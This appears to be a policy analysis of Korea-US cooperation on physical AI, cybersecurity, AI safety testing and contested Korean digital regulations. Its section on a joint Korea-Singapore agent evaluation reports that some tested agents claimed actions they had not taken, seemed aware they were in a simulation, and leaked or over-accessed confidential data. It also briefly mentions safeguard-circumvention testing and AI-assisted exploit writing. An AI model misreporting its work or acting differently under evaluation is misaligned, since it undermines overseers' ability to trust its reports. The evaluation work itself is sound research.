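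AMCHAM supports investment in both directions. In September, eight weeks before telling Ha it backed Korea's ambitions, it held a seminar with the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry where both urged Korean companies to expand in the US (Lee, 2026, *AMCHAM, KCCI urge Korean firms to seize US opportunities*). This is normal work for a chamber of commerce, but Ha should not expect AMCHAM to favor Korea when a company can afford only one plant.

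### What physical AI needs

Hwang's report of the roundtable described linking Korean manufacturing with American AI. A robot that welds ship parts would be an example.

The shipyard first needs data from cameras and sensors that record how an experienced welder moves the torch, how much current flows and whether the seam holds. Engineers then build a virtual copy of the ship section, in which the robot can practice thousands of variations without wasting steel. Many times a second, control software turns what the robot has learned into commands for its motors. The software has to run on a chip in or near the robot, since commands from a distant data center could arrive too late. The robot must also be precise and sturdy enough to work in a shipyard.

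Data is the hardest part to buy. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but the internet has no comparable record of decades of skilled welding. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential cybersecurity adviser, told the October panel that Korea should turn the tacit knowledge of its craftsmen (skills that are hard to write down) into training data for humanoid robots. He said the industry was already working on this.

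Korean manufacturers have the factories and the craftsmen, and they are used to robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers in Korea in 2023, the highest rate in the world. Most of those robots repeat programmed movements, so the high count does not prove that Korea leads in physical AI. Samsung is also the largest shareholder in Korea's Rainbow Robotics, and Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, whose engineers are mostly in Massachusetts.

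American companies sell much of the rest:

- Nvidia has the widest range, with processors for training, software for simulation and small computers that go inside robots.
- Qualcomm sells low-power chips for robots, cameras and machines. It competes there with Nvidia and with DeepX, a Korean startup.
- PTC's software holds 3D designs and records of every part and change, which engineers need for an accurate virtual copy. In November 2025 PTC agreed to sell its business in software that collects live data from machines, so a factory may need another supplier for that.

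The government wants Korea to win 20% of the world market for humanoids, but Lee Jun-seok, a member of parliament for the Reform Party, told the October panel that specialized machines such as welding robots may suit factories better. He recalled a Chinese exhibition where crowds gathered around dancing humanoids but buyers went to the toilet-cleaning robots. One exhibition is weak evidence, but he is probably right about the next few years, because a machine built for one job is easier to make reliable.

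Lee Do-kyung, who runs the robotics company Bone AI, wants Korean factories to build and repair drones and other military systems based on American technology for US forces and their allies in the region. He said a replacement motor from the American mainland can take three to four months to arrive by sea. His company would benefit from this policy, but the delay is a real problem that Korean factories could help solve.

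### Results so far

Samsung's work with Nvidia has produced one of the clearest measured results. Chipmakers have to distort the patterns on their printing masks so that the circuits come out in the right shape, and calculating the distortions takes an enormous amount of computing. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that its software and processors had made this calculation 20 times faster at Samsung. The speedup applies to one step in preparing a chip for production, not to chipmaking as a whole.

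LG Electronics rebuilt its appliance factory in Changwon with robots, sensors and a virtual copy of the production line. It reports that productivity rose by 17% and energy efficiency by 30%, while the cost of quality problems fell by 70%. These figures cover a whole factory, which makes them more useful to other manufacturers. But LG changed the building, the machines and the software together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from AI. LG also sells smart-factory services and Nvidia sells processors, and both companies chose which results to publish.

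Neither case involves humanoid robots. Hyundai plans to use Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, so the first large test of this Korean-American combination will probably take place in America.

Smaller manufacturers may find it hard to copy LG. Cho Yong-min, a partner at PwC Korea, blamed failed corporate AI projects on a lack of strategy, data and preparation rather than on the technology, according to Lee (2026), in *[FORUM] Korea urged to navigate fractured global economy with AI transformation*. Ha said on 26 October that regional industries would decide whether Korea's AI transformation succeeded, but that policies designed in Seoul were not reaching them well, the Electronic Times reported. American suppliers with local sales staff might help reach those industries, though the suppliers will go first to the customers with the most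 money.

### Who keeps the data and the know-how?

When a shipyard records its best welders, its software supplier would also like to own the recordings. Korea's law on industrial digital transformation, in force since 2022, gives the right to use and profit from industrial data to whoever generated it through substantial investment and effort, usually the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer passes the data to another company, both may use it unless they agree otherwise. A shipyard therefore needs a contract specifying whether an American supplier may use its recordings to improve a product the supplier also sells to other shipyards.

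The supplier can also fairly argue that a model trained on data from many factories will probably work better than one trained on data from a single factory, and that every customer benefits. This argument is more persuasive to a small parts maker with little data than to Samsung or Hyundai, which have plenty and compete with the supplier's other customers. Large manufacturers can keep their data on their own computers, which is one use for the processors that Nvidia promised them. They may have to do this with data on some chipmaking and shipbuilding processes, because Korean companies must notify the government or get its approval before sending designated core technologies abroad.

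Workers have weaker rights to the recordings than either company. Privacy law covers recordings in which a person can be identified, and an employer must consult its labor-management council before installing equipment that monitors staff, but neither rule gives workers a share of the income from the recordings.

Unions have focused on jobs. In January 2026, after Hyundai presented its plans for Atlas, Hyundai Motor's union said that not one such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between labor and management. President Lee replied that society could not avoid the change and had to adapt to it. The union's bargaining position has since strengthened, because a labor law amendment that took effect in March gives unions more room to strike over management decisions that affect working conditions.

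The conflict is likely to be milder in shipyards than in car plants. Lim says shipyards already struggle to find enough skilled workers, while in a car plant a robot may take a job that someone wants to keep. But welders' tacit knowledge is hard to record without their cooperation, and a welder who expects the robot to replace him has little reason to demonstrate his best work.

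## What could the two countries do together on cybersecurity and AI safety?

A Korean shipyard that gives its welders' recordings to an American software supplier has to trust both companies' security. Lee reported that participants at the roundtable called AI safety, cybersecurity and international standards important to "a trusted AI ecosystem", but the published accounts contain no proposal on any of them. The practical options are fairly modest. The two governments could warn each other about attacks faster, American AI companies could let Korea's testing institute examine their models before release, and each country could accept more of the other's product tests.

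### Korea's recent breaches

Within a year, hackers and one former employee exposed the data of much of the Korean population.

| Company | Came to light | Extent | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | April 2025 | 23.2 million subscribers | Malware had been on its servers since 2021, and it stored SIM card keys unencrypted |
| KT | September 2025 | About 22,000 subscribers | Criminals connected rogue base stations, helped by a certificate that all of KT's small stations shared |
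| Lotte Card | September 2025 | 2.97 million customers | A server lacked a patch from 2017 |
| Coupang | November 2025 | 33.7 million accounts | A former employee still had a key for forging logins |
| Kyowon | January 2026 | Systems with data on about 5.5 million people | Ransomware spread across its servers |

KT's breach was the smallest, but 368 customers lost about 240 million won to unauthorized mobile payments.

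The privacy regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won in August 2025, the regulator's largest fine up to then, and the company sued in January 2026 to cancel it. The science ministry concluded that SK Telecom, and later KT, had to let customers leave without a termination fee. For Coupang, an online retailer, the maximum legal fine of 3% of revenue came to about 1.2 trillion won.

In October 2025 the government announced checks of about 1,600 IT systems in public bodies, finance and telecoms. It also said it would seek the power to investigate a suspected breach without waiting for the company to report it. In February 2026 parliament raised the maximum privacy fine to 10% of revenue for the worst cases, such as a grossly negligent leak that harms at least 10 million people. Higher fines encourage directors to spend money on security but also to hide breaches, so the power to investigate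 early is probably the more useful change.

### How AI changes the race to fix flaws

Researchers traditionally find software flaws by reading the code, or by feeding the program millions of odd inputs until it crashes and then working out why. They may need weeks more to write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. AI models can now do much of this work, and many copies can examine different parts of a program at once.

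A team of Americans and Koreans gave one of the best early demonstrations of AI finding and repairing software flaws. In August 2025 Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won a contest organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The finalists' systems, which had to work without human help, together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have improved a lot since then.

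Attackers benefit from AI too. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions, and an AI model can help turn the difference into a working attack within hours. Installing patches has therefore become the slow step for defenders, because a bank or phone company has to test each one before putting it on systems that must keep running. The flaw at Lotte Card could be found without AI, and it remained open because no one had installed a patch that was eight years old.

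Korea's internet security agency, KISA, began testing an OpenAI model for cybersecurity in June 2026, about two weeks after the science ministry confirmed that it would join OpenAI's access program for governments, according to 이데일리's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동* (2026). In July, Lee (2026) reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* that the ministry also planned a Korean model for public bodies.

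### What Washington and Palo Alto Networks can offer

The two governments have had a Strategic Cybersecurity Cooperation Framework since April 2023. Under it, they share information about threats and discuss how their mutual defense treaty applies to cyberspace. They cooperate mainly because of North Korea. In January 2025 Korea, the US and Japan jointly blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $660 million in cryptocurrency during 2024. American and Korean agencies have also published joint warnings with technical details that companies can use to search their systems for intruders.

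It would also help if the two countries agreed on a rule for who is told first when AI finds a serious flaw in software they both use. An early warning would let Korean companies protect themselves before the details became public. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and intelligence agencies on either side may want to keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, cloud security and software that detects signs of an intrusion, and has a team that investigates breaches. Because it has customers in many countries, it can detect an attack in one and block it in another, which is hard for a supplier that works only in Korea. In 2025 it agreed to buy CyberArk, whose products control who may use which passwords and keys. Such tools might have helped Coupang but would have done little for KT, whose weakness was in its own base stations.

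The company has an interest in making Korean executives worry about AI attacks, as its speaker did at AMCHAM's July forum. Its own products can also let attackers in, as happened in 2024, when hackers broke into organizations through a flaw in its firewall software.

### Korea's AI Safety Institute

The South Korean government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as part of ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The institute tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether users can get around the model's safeguards. It has no power to approve or block a release. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told the news site ZDNet Korea in November that the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with that evidence.

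김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compared the institute with its foreign counterparts, mostly using figures from the office of a ruling-party lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon:

| Country | Staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 |
| US | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23 |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 in 2026 | Over 80 |
| UK | About 200, more than half of them technical | About 122 |

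The staff figures probably exaggerate Korea's weakness, because Korea's figure covers only the people who test models, while the others may include administrators and policy staff. The equipment shortage is easier to judge. The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, and a common type of server with eight 80 GB GPUs holds 640 GB. If the institute's servers are of that type, one copy of the model would occupy two of the five. This matters mainly for models anyone can download, since companies such as OpenAI run their own models and give testers access over the internet.

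The science ministry's 2027 budget proposal included 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) puts spending on AI performance and infrastructure at 224 times that amount. Some of the gap is unavoidable because processors cost far more than evaluators. But the government could double the institute's budget with about 0.15% of the performance and infrastructure money. The ministry has promised a safety plan in December.

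Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring. That would also make its results more credible abroad, because the institute now belongs to a state research body and tests the models from the government's own foundation model project.

The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but released only their names and the types of test, not the results, ZDNet Korea reported in June. People in the industry suspected that it didn't want to show how far Korean models were behind American ones. Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses.

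### The joint test with Singapore

The institute ran its most detailed published test with its counterpart in Singapore. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents leak confidential information while doing ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. An agent is an AI model that can use tools such as email, calendars and databases to carry out a task.

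The two institutes designed 12 tasks together, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. In one, the agent had to pass departing employees' useful files to their successors without including sensitive material. Each institute then built its own version of the office, with mostly simulated tools and a second AI model playing the user. They left irrelevant files and records in place, so the agent had to decide what to open.

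The researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Some measured whether the agent did the job, and others whether it handled the data properly. An AI judge read the record of each run, including the emails the agent had sent, because an agent's final answer might not mention a leak.

One problem was how to score an agent that fails early, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in one. The researchers left untested criteria out of the safety score and counted them separately. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria and the agent gives up after the steps that four of them cover. It could score 100% on those four, but the separate count would show that the other six were never tested.

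None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished a job but opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person. Some reported actions they had not taken, and some behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. Baek and colleagues conclude that testers should measure an agent's ability and its handling of data separately. The AI judge sometimes misread the criteria, so companies that test their own agents this way should have people check a sample of the results.

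The study is small and doesn't name the three agents, so companies can't use its results to choose one. The agents are at least ten months old, because Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) summarized the finished exercise in January. The study's method is more useful than its results, and Korea and the US could apply it to newer agents.

### Access to American models

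In June 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to share testing methods and use its Korean-language data in joint evaluations. Korea was the fourth country to form such a partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The next day the science ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers testing AI agents and quickly sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry had made a similar agreement with Google DeepMind in April.

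These agreements have not solved the institute's main problem, which is getting access to models before their release. Five months later, Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that companies don't invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to, and that Korea would have to secure this access through diplomacy and new rules. None of the three companies was on the published list for Ha's roundtable, so he would have to raise the issue with them elsewhere.

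The companies have some good reasons to hesitate. Each additional tester increases the risk that a model's secrets or dangerous abilities could leak, and dozens of governments could make the same request. Korea's best argument is that it can find problems others miss, because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English. An American test may not show how the model behaves for Korean users.

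The natural American partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In July it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its ability to help with cyberattacks, for biological risks and for weak safeguards. Under the Technology Prosperity Deal, CAISI and the Korean institute are meant to work more closely, but there is no clear public evidence that they have tested a model together. Korea was one of nine participants in an earlier joint test of agents by the international network of AI institutes, but the US did not take part. A sensible first project would be to give one American model the same dangerous requests in English and Korean and publish the differences in its responses.

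Kim would also like Korea to volunteer if the US and China ever need another country to check each other's AI systems, though he told ZDNet Korea in September that this was still only a hope. China might not accept a US military ally in that role. The UK, another American ally, is also a stronger candidate than Korea. 김 reported that in October Microsoft named the UK as the country to lead work on international AI safety standards.

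### How a standard becomes a condition of sale

A technical standard usually starts as a voluntary document in which engineers from companies, universities and governments agree on how to build, manage or test something. It becomes a condition of sale when a law refers to it, a government agency requires it in a tender, or a large customer writes it into contracts. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, told ZDNet Korea that OpenAI and Anthropic don't create a standard just by using the word, because writing a document is different from giving it authority.

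ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an early example for AI. It sets out how an organization should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct problems. Jung (2026) reported in *APR obtains two international AI certifications* that the Korean beauty company APR had obtained a certificate for it in September. The certificate shows a foreign customer that an auditor has checked APR's procedures, but not that a particular AI model gives safe answers.

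UL Solutions earns money from this process. A manufacturer sends it a product and technical documents, and its engineers test the product against a standard. If the product passes, the manufacturer may use UL's mark, and inspectors later return to the factory to check that the product hasn't changed. UL standards already cover self-driving machines and the security of connected devices, which makes them relevant to physical AI. As with other certifiers, the companies it judges pay its fees, so it relies on its reputation to resist their pressure.

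AI products are harder to certify than household appliances because the developer can update the model the week after the test. A certificate should therefore name the version tested and specify which changes require a new test.

Mutual recognition means each country accepts tests done in the other. A Korean robot maker could then test once for both markets, and so could an American company selling sensors to Korean factories. Korea and the US already do this for some telecoms equipment. In the November 2025 fact sheet, Korea also agreed to remove its limit of 50,000 on American cars admitted under US safety standards.

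Kim Myung-joo also wants other countries to accept Korean AI test results, so that Korean tests don't add to companies' costs. The difficulty is deciding which results would be valid in another country. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network should give much the same result in Seoul and Washington. How a model answers a distressed teenager in Korean has to be tested in Korean, though the US could still accept the result.

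### Shared defenses and protected markets

The case for shared defenses is strong where the same attackers target both countries. But security is also a convenient reason to exclude a foreign competitor, and outsiders often can't check whether the threat is real because the evidence is secret.

American companies have some reason to complain about Korea's rules for selling to the public sector, including its security certification for cloud services. The intelligence service also requires many products on government networks to use encryption modules it has validated, which favors companies that build Korean algorithms into their products. The service can argue that, with North Korea next door, South Korea should know exactly what protects its networks.

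Requiring everyone to use the same security product is risky wherever it comes from, and past failures don't clearly favor either country's suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Korean banks and public bodies have long made customers install Korean security programs, and North Korean hackers have used flaws in such software to break into Korean companies.

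Testing could become a protected market too. Kim Myung-joo wants private companies to take on much of the institute's specialist work, and the institute to help them reach a global level. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* describes Selectstar, which already tests companies' AI services for weaknesses. If Korean law later required such tests, UL Solutions would want to compete for them on equal terms with companies that the institute had helped develop.

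The dispute over Coupang shows how quickly a security case can become a trade case. Coupang does most of its business in Korea, but its parent company is American. In January 2026, two of its American investors asked the US government to investigate what they considered Korea's discriminatory treatment of the company. The record fine for SK Telecom is good evidence that Korean regulators punish Korean companies too, but it doesn't prove that they treated Coupang fairly. That depends on whether they applied the same rules in proportion to the harm. It would help Korea answer such complaints if its regulators published how they calculate each fine.

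## Which Korean rules do American technology companies want changed?

Neither Lee nor 황 reported which rules James Kim had in mind when he spoke of a "predictable, business-friendly" policy environment. AMCHAM, American trade associations and the US government have published their demands elsewhere. Those documents can't show what the seven companies told Ha, but they show that AMCHAM usually uses "business-friendly" to mean having fewer requirements that exist only in Korea.

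### What AMCHAM and Washington have asked for

AMCHAM's most detailed requests are in AMCHAM Korea's *Business Environment Insight Report* (2026). It covers 75 issues in 11 industries, up from 66 issues a year earlier, according to AMCHAM Korea's news page. On digital business, the chamber wants:

- a narrow reading of "high-impact AI", the category that the AI Basic Act regulates most closely
- clear rules that let developers train AI on copyrighted material
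- permission to hold mid-level government data on shared cloud servers
- an end to the rule that makes internet providers pay each other for traffic
- withdrawal of the bills on online platforms
- fewer laws that require foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea.

The digital chapter contains no request about map data, although Apple has applied for the data and Apple Korea recently had a vice chair on AMCHAM's board.

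Kim's phrase also appears almost word for word in AMCHAM Korea's *AMCHAM Business Survey 2026* (2026). When asked which AI reforms were urgent, 67% of respondents chose "predictable and business-friendly AI regulatory frameworks", an option so broad that few companies would object to it. Easier cross-border data transfer came second with 41%, and only 19% chose data center policy.

In the same survey, 68.8% called Korea's regulatory environment restrictive or very restrictive. AMCHAM gives no sample size, but the percentages fit 64 answers, 44 of them in those two categories. The chamber has about 800 member companies and affiliates, so probably fewer than one in ten responded. The result in AMCHAM's headline, *Korea Slips to Third Place as Regional HQ Destination* (2026), is based on an even smaller sample. Those percentages fit 51 answers, with 30 for Singapore, 9 for Hong Kong and 6 for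 Korea, so Korea lost second place by about three votes.

The US government lists foreign trade barriers in an annual report, which USTR (2026) sent to Congress on 31 March after asking for public comments. The section on Korea grew from seven pages to ten, partly because of a new complaint about AI procurement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. Much of the report repeats what exporters told the government, so it is good evidence of what they object to but weaker evidence that they are right.

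### The AI Basic Act

The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose services affect Korean users. Its main duties are:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label what it generates | Providers of generative AI; the advance notice also applies to high-impact AI |
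| Manage risks, keep records, explain results and have people oversee the system | Providers of high-impact AI |
| Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Developers of advanced models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Appoint a representative in Korea | Foreign companies with no Korean office that have over 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI revenue or a million daily Korean users |

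High-impact AI is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, such as medical devices, hiring, lending and energy supply. An American company that sells Korean employers software for ranking job applicants would probably have to explain the main criteria behind a ranking and make sure a person can intervene. A chatbot that answers questions about the employer's holiday policy would need only the notice and the label.

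The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial for Apple or AWS. The government has suspended most investigations and fines for the first year, but customers can still sue. Large companies are more affected by legal fees, product changes and the risk of launching a service that a regulator later decides is high-impact. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, therefore advises companies to assess compliance before they enter the market.

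AMCHAM welcomes the grace period and objects mainly to the act's vagueness, with some justification. The Electronic Times reported that the science ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the act by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties.

Korean companies make the same complaint, so this is hardly a dispute between the two countries. According to the Busan Ilbo, the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes in October and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027. Small companies and startups also say they aren't ready, according to Kim of the Electronic Times. The government has not announced a decision.

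Korean civic groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, think the act is too weak. Their strongest argument concerns people who are judged by AI without using it, such as rejected job applicants. The software company's customer is the employer, which may count as a mere user with few duties of its own. ZDNet Korea reported similar criticism in November that the act leaves unclear who must manage which risks and offers too little help to victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. A longer grace period would not help these people, and it would not help companies much unless the ministry also published clearer definitions.

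Parliament passed a first set of amendments in December 2025, before the act took effect, and they came into force on 21 July 2026. Public bodies now have to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state supports groups who have difficulty using AI, 이데일리 reported. Between 22 June and 3 August lawmakers filed nine more bills, which 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes. They pull in different directions:

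- One would drop the labeling duty for simple edits such as color correction.
- Another would have developers add marks that machines can read, while service companies add labels that people can see.
- A third would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security.
- A fourth would count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

All nine were pending in August, and there is no sign that any has since become law.

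On 6 November, Ha said he wanted AI legislation that companies could predict and the public could feel safe with, according to the Electronic Times. He and Kim both want predictable rules, but they could still disagree about how strict those rules should be.

### Cloud services for the public sector

A company that wants to sell cloud services to Korean public bodies needs a certificate from the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which has three levels. At every level, the data must stay in Korea. At the upper two, the provider must also keep government data on physically separate equipment. AMCHAM wants the middle level to allow logical separation, in which customers share machines but software keeps their data apart. Cloud companies make their money by sharing hardware among many customers, so reserving equipment for one government is expensive.

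By April 2025 the leading American providers had obtained the lowest certificate, which covers public information without personal data. AMCHAM says this has barely helped, because the National Intelligence Service has not put them on its list of approved suppliers. The service introduced a new security framework in September 2025, and American companies told USTR they feared it would require physical separation for most government data. The Korean government has also considered making CSAP voluntary and giving the intelligence service sole authority over public-sector approvals. BSA (2026), a software industry association, warned USTR that the planned changes could further reduce American access. In November 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) still listed the public cloud market among the main obstacles in Korea.

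A column in Financial News (2026) defends the rules as minimum safeguards for the data of public institutions and critical infrastructure, and notes that the US restricts foreign apps on similar grounds. A stronger argument for the Korean side is that American law has, since 2018, allowed US authorities to demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. Another is that the US Defense Department generally requires its cloud contractors to keep its data on American territory.

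Keeping data in Korea does not make it safe. In September 2025, a fire at a government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Korea's rules are reasonable for sensitive records but hard to justify at the lowest level, where the information is already public and the American companies have passed the required test.

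The new complaint about AI procurement concerns a May 2025 tender in which the science ministry accepted bids for GPUs and cloud services only from Korean companies. In Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers*, a ministry official said there were specific circumstances behind the decision. The tender appears to be the purchase of about 13,000 GPUs through three Korean cloud companies. If so, Nvidia got the order for the GPUs, but AWS could not bid to run them.

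### Map data

Companies need government permission to take detailed maps of Korea abroad. The dispute is over maps at a scale of 1:5,000, on which one centimeter represents 50 meters. Google has had to use 1:25,000 maps, on which one centimeter represents 250 meters, and its driving and walking directions in Korea have been worse as a result. Google first asked for the more detailed maps in 2007, and Apple has also applied for them.

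USTR wrote that Korea had not approved any exports of location data by the end of 2025. It objected to conditions such as building a data center in Korea, saying they discriminated against foreign companies.

The Korean government mainly worries that someone could combine accurate coordinates with satellite images to target military sites. North Korea makes this a real risk, though its forces can presumably get both from other sources. Korean map companies also object that Google would have an unfair advantage. Taxpayers paid for the maps, and Naver and Kakao keep their servers in Korea, where regulators can inspect them and the state can tax the business. Google could use the same data without accepting either condition. According to Asia Business Daily's *KITA Publishes Report on Country-by-Country Comparison and Implications of U.S.-Driven Digital Trade*, a Korean trade association found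 that Korea regulates digital markets less than the OECD average and that map data was the main exception likely to cause trade disputes.

Korea has moved furthest on map data exports. Google offered in September 2025 to blur sensitive sites and hide coordinates, and the government appears to have given it conditional approval in February 2026. In November CCIA applauded Korea's "steps to enable the export" of the data. It is unclear from that wording whether the maps have left the country, and the status of Apple's application is also unclear.

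### Online platforms

Korean lawmakers have proposed two kinds of platform law. One would ban the largest platforms from practices such as ranking their own products above competitors'. The other, often called the Fairness Act, would require platforms to give the merchants who sell through them written contracts and advance notice of changes, and would protect merchants who organize to negotiate together. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition regulator, could impose penalties of up to 10% of sales. Lawmakers reintroduced this bill in December 2025, and American trade groups were still lobbying against it in November 2026.

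AMCHAM argues that the bills would burden American companies most and duplicate existing law. It wants parliament to drop them and wants the KFTC to raid fewer offices.

The Korean case for the Fairness Act rests on events in 2024, when two shopping sites, TMON and WeMakePrice, stopped paying the merchants who sold through them. CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft* cites losses of 1.5 trillion won and the lawmaker Kim Nam-geun's argument that shorter payment deadlines would stop platforms from diverting merchants' money. Neither site was American. The bills would also bind Naver and Kakao, and Korea's largest food delivery app belongs to a German company. economicpopulist's *big tech zeal to weaponize trade* makes the general point that such laws apply to dominant companies wherever they are based.

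American critics reply that a neutral law can still be enforced unfairly. In *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) found that the KFTC's average penalty on American companies between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for Korean ones. The report was written for ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. Its figure compares some of the world's largest companies with Korean defendants of every size. Without cases of abuse of market dominance, which make up 87% of the penalties on American companies, the ratio falls to three. The KFTC's 2016 fine of about 1.03 trillion won on Qualcomm, which Korea's Supreme Court upheld in 2023, probably raises the American average a great deal.

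CCIA (2026) tried to allow for size by comparing penalties with business activity, and still found that American companies paid four to seven times as much. That is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the American companies broke the law more seriously. To find out, someone would have to compare the fines for similar conduct by, say, Google and Naver.

### Network fees

People arguing over network fees confuse a Korean rule from 2016 with a law that doesn't exist. Under the rule, the internet provider that sends more data has to pay the one that receives it. In most other countries, large providers exchange traffic without charge because both benefit. If KT hosts a server full of popular videos and SK Broadband's customers watch them, KT owes SK Broadband money for every video. KT therefore has a reason to charge the video company more or not to host the server at all.

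A proposed law would make content companies such as Netflix and Google pay Korean internet providers directly. Lawmakers have filed several such bills since 2020, but none has passed, Financial News (2026) reported. In April USTR complained on X that Korea was the only country to impose network usage fees. An official in the presidential office replied that this was untrue because no law enforced them, according to The Korea Times. The official was right about content companies, but the reply did not address the 2016 rule, which is the one AMCHAM wants abolished.

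Korean internet providers say that a few foreign companies fill their networks without paying a fair share of the cost. In late 2022 Google accounted for more than a quarter of Korean internet traffic and Naver for less than 2%, yet Naver pays for its connection. This argument is weakened by the fact that the providers' own customers request the videos and already pay to receive them. Open Net, a Korean civic group that campaigns for internet freedom, has opposed the fee bills for years.

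### The promise in the Joint Fact Sheet

In November 2025 the two governments committed to ensuring that US companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in digital rules, including those on network fees and online platforms. They also promised to make it easier to transfer location and other data across borders.

The two governments tend to argue about different halves of that sentence. Korean officials usually answer the charge of discrimination, and their answer is good when a law also applies to Korean companies. American officials and companies also complain about barriers, and a rule can be an unnecessary barrier even if it treats everyone alike, as with the 2016 traffic rule. The fact sheet doesn't specify who decides what is necessary.

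Korea's presidential office said in April that it stood by the pledge. American reactions have been mixed. On the first anniversary, CCIA praised the steps on map data and a new right for companies to keep their lawyers' advice confidential during investigations, but called the pending platform bills inconsistent with the spirit of the deal. The House Judiciary Committee was harsher, publishing an interim report in July 2026 that found Korea's practices discriminatory. The report's footnotes cite documents that seem to come from Coupang, the company whose treatment prompted the inquiry, so the report is closer to an argument for one side than to a neutral review.

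Korea's revised Network Act, which penalizes false information online, has added to the dispute. The US State Department said in July that the law could hurt American platforms and free speech (Park, 2026, *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*). In August, Korea's foreign ministry rejected similar criticism from Republican lawmakers and said the law protected users (Bahk, 2026, *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*).

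Despite these complaints, Washington had not used its strongest response as of September. USTR had not opened an investigation in response to the petition over Coupang, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* (2026).

### Have the rules deterred investment?

AMCHAM says they have, but most of its evidence consists of companies' own statements. Its best example is an American streaming platform, clearly Amazon's Twitch, that left Korea in 2024 and blamed network costs ten times higher than elsewhere. The company acted on its stated reason and gave up its Korean users. Still, Korean competitors stayed in business under the same rules, and Twitch may have had other reasons to leave. AMCHAM also says, without giving a source, that fees in Korea are up to 100 times those in other major markets, which is ten times Twitch's figure.

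Other American companies have kept investing. Netflix announced in 2023 that it would spend $2.5 billion on Korean productions over four years, while it was still in court with SK Broadband over network fees. Amazon, which owns Twitch, promised more than $5 billion for Korean data centers less than two years after Twitch left. Both companies might have invested more under different rules, so their decisions don't show that the current ones are harmless.

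The national investment figures seem to support AMCHAM's argument better, but they can't isolate the effect of a cloud certificate or a platform bill that never passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the total value of American direct investment in Korea stayed roughly flat from 2015 to 2025, ending at $37.4 billion, while Korean investment in the US more than doubled to $95.2 billion. These totals cover every industry, from cars to insurance, and American subsidies and tariffs gave Korean companies strong reasons to build in the US.

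AMCHAM's own survey weakens the case further. About 42% of respondents planned to increase their investment in Korea in 2026, and 11% planned to reduce it. Asked what held Korea back as a regional headquarters, 71% named labor policy, 61% named rules that are unique to Korea or out of line with global standards, and 54% named legal risks for executives. Only 18% chose digital and data regulation, though some may have counted it among the rules unique to Korea. Technology companies might answer differently, but AMCHAM does not publish their answers separately.

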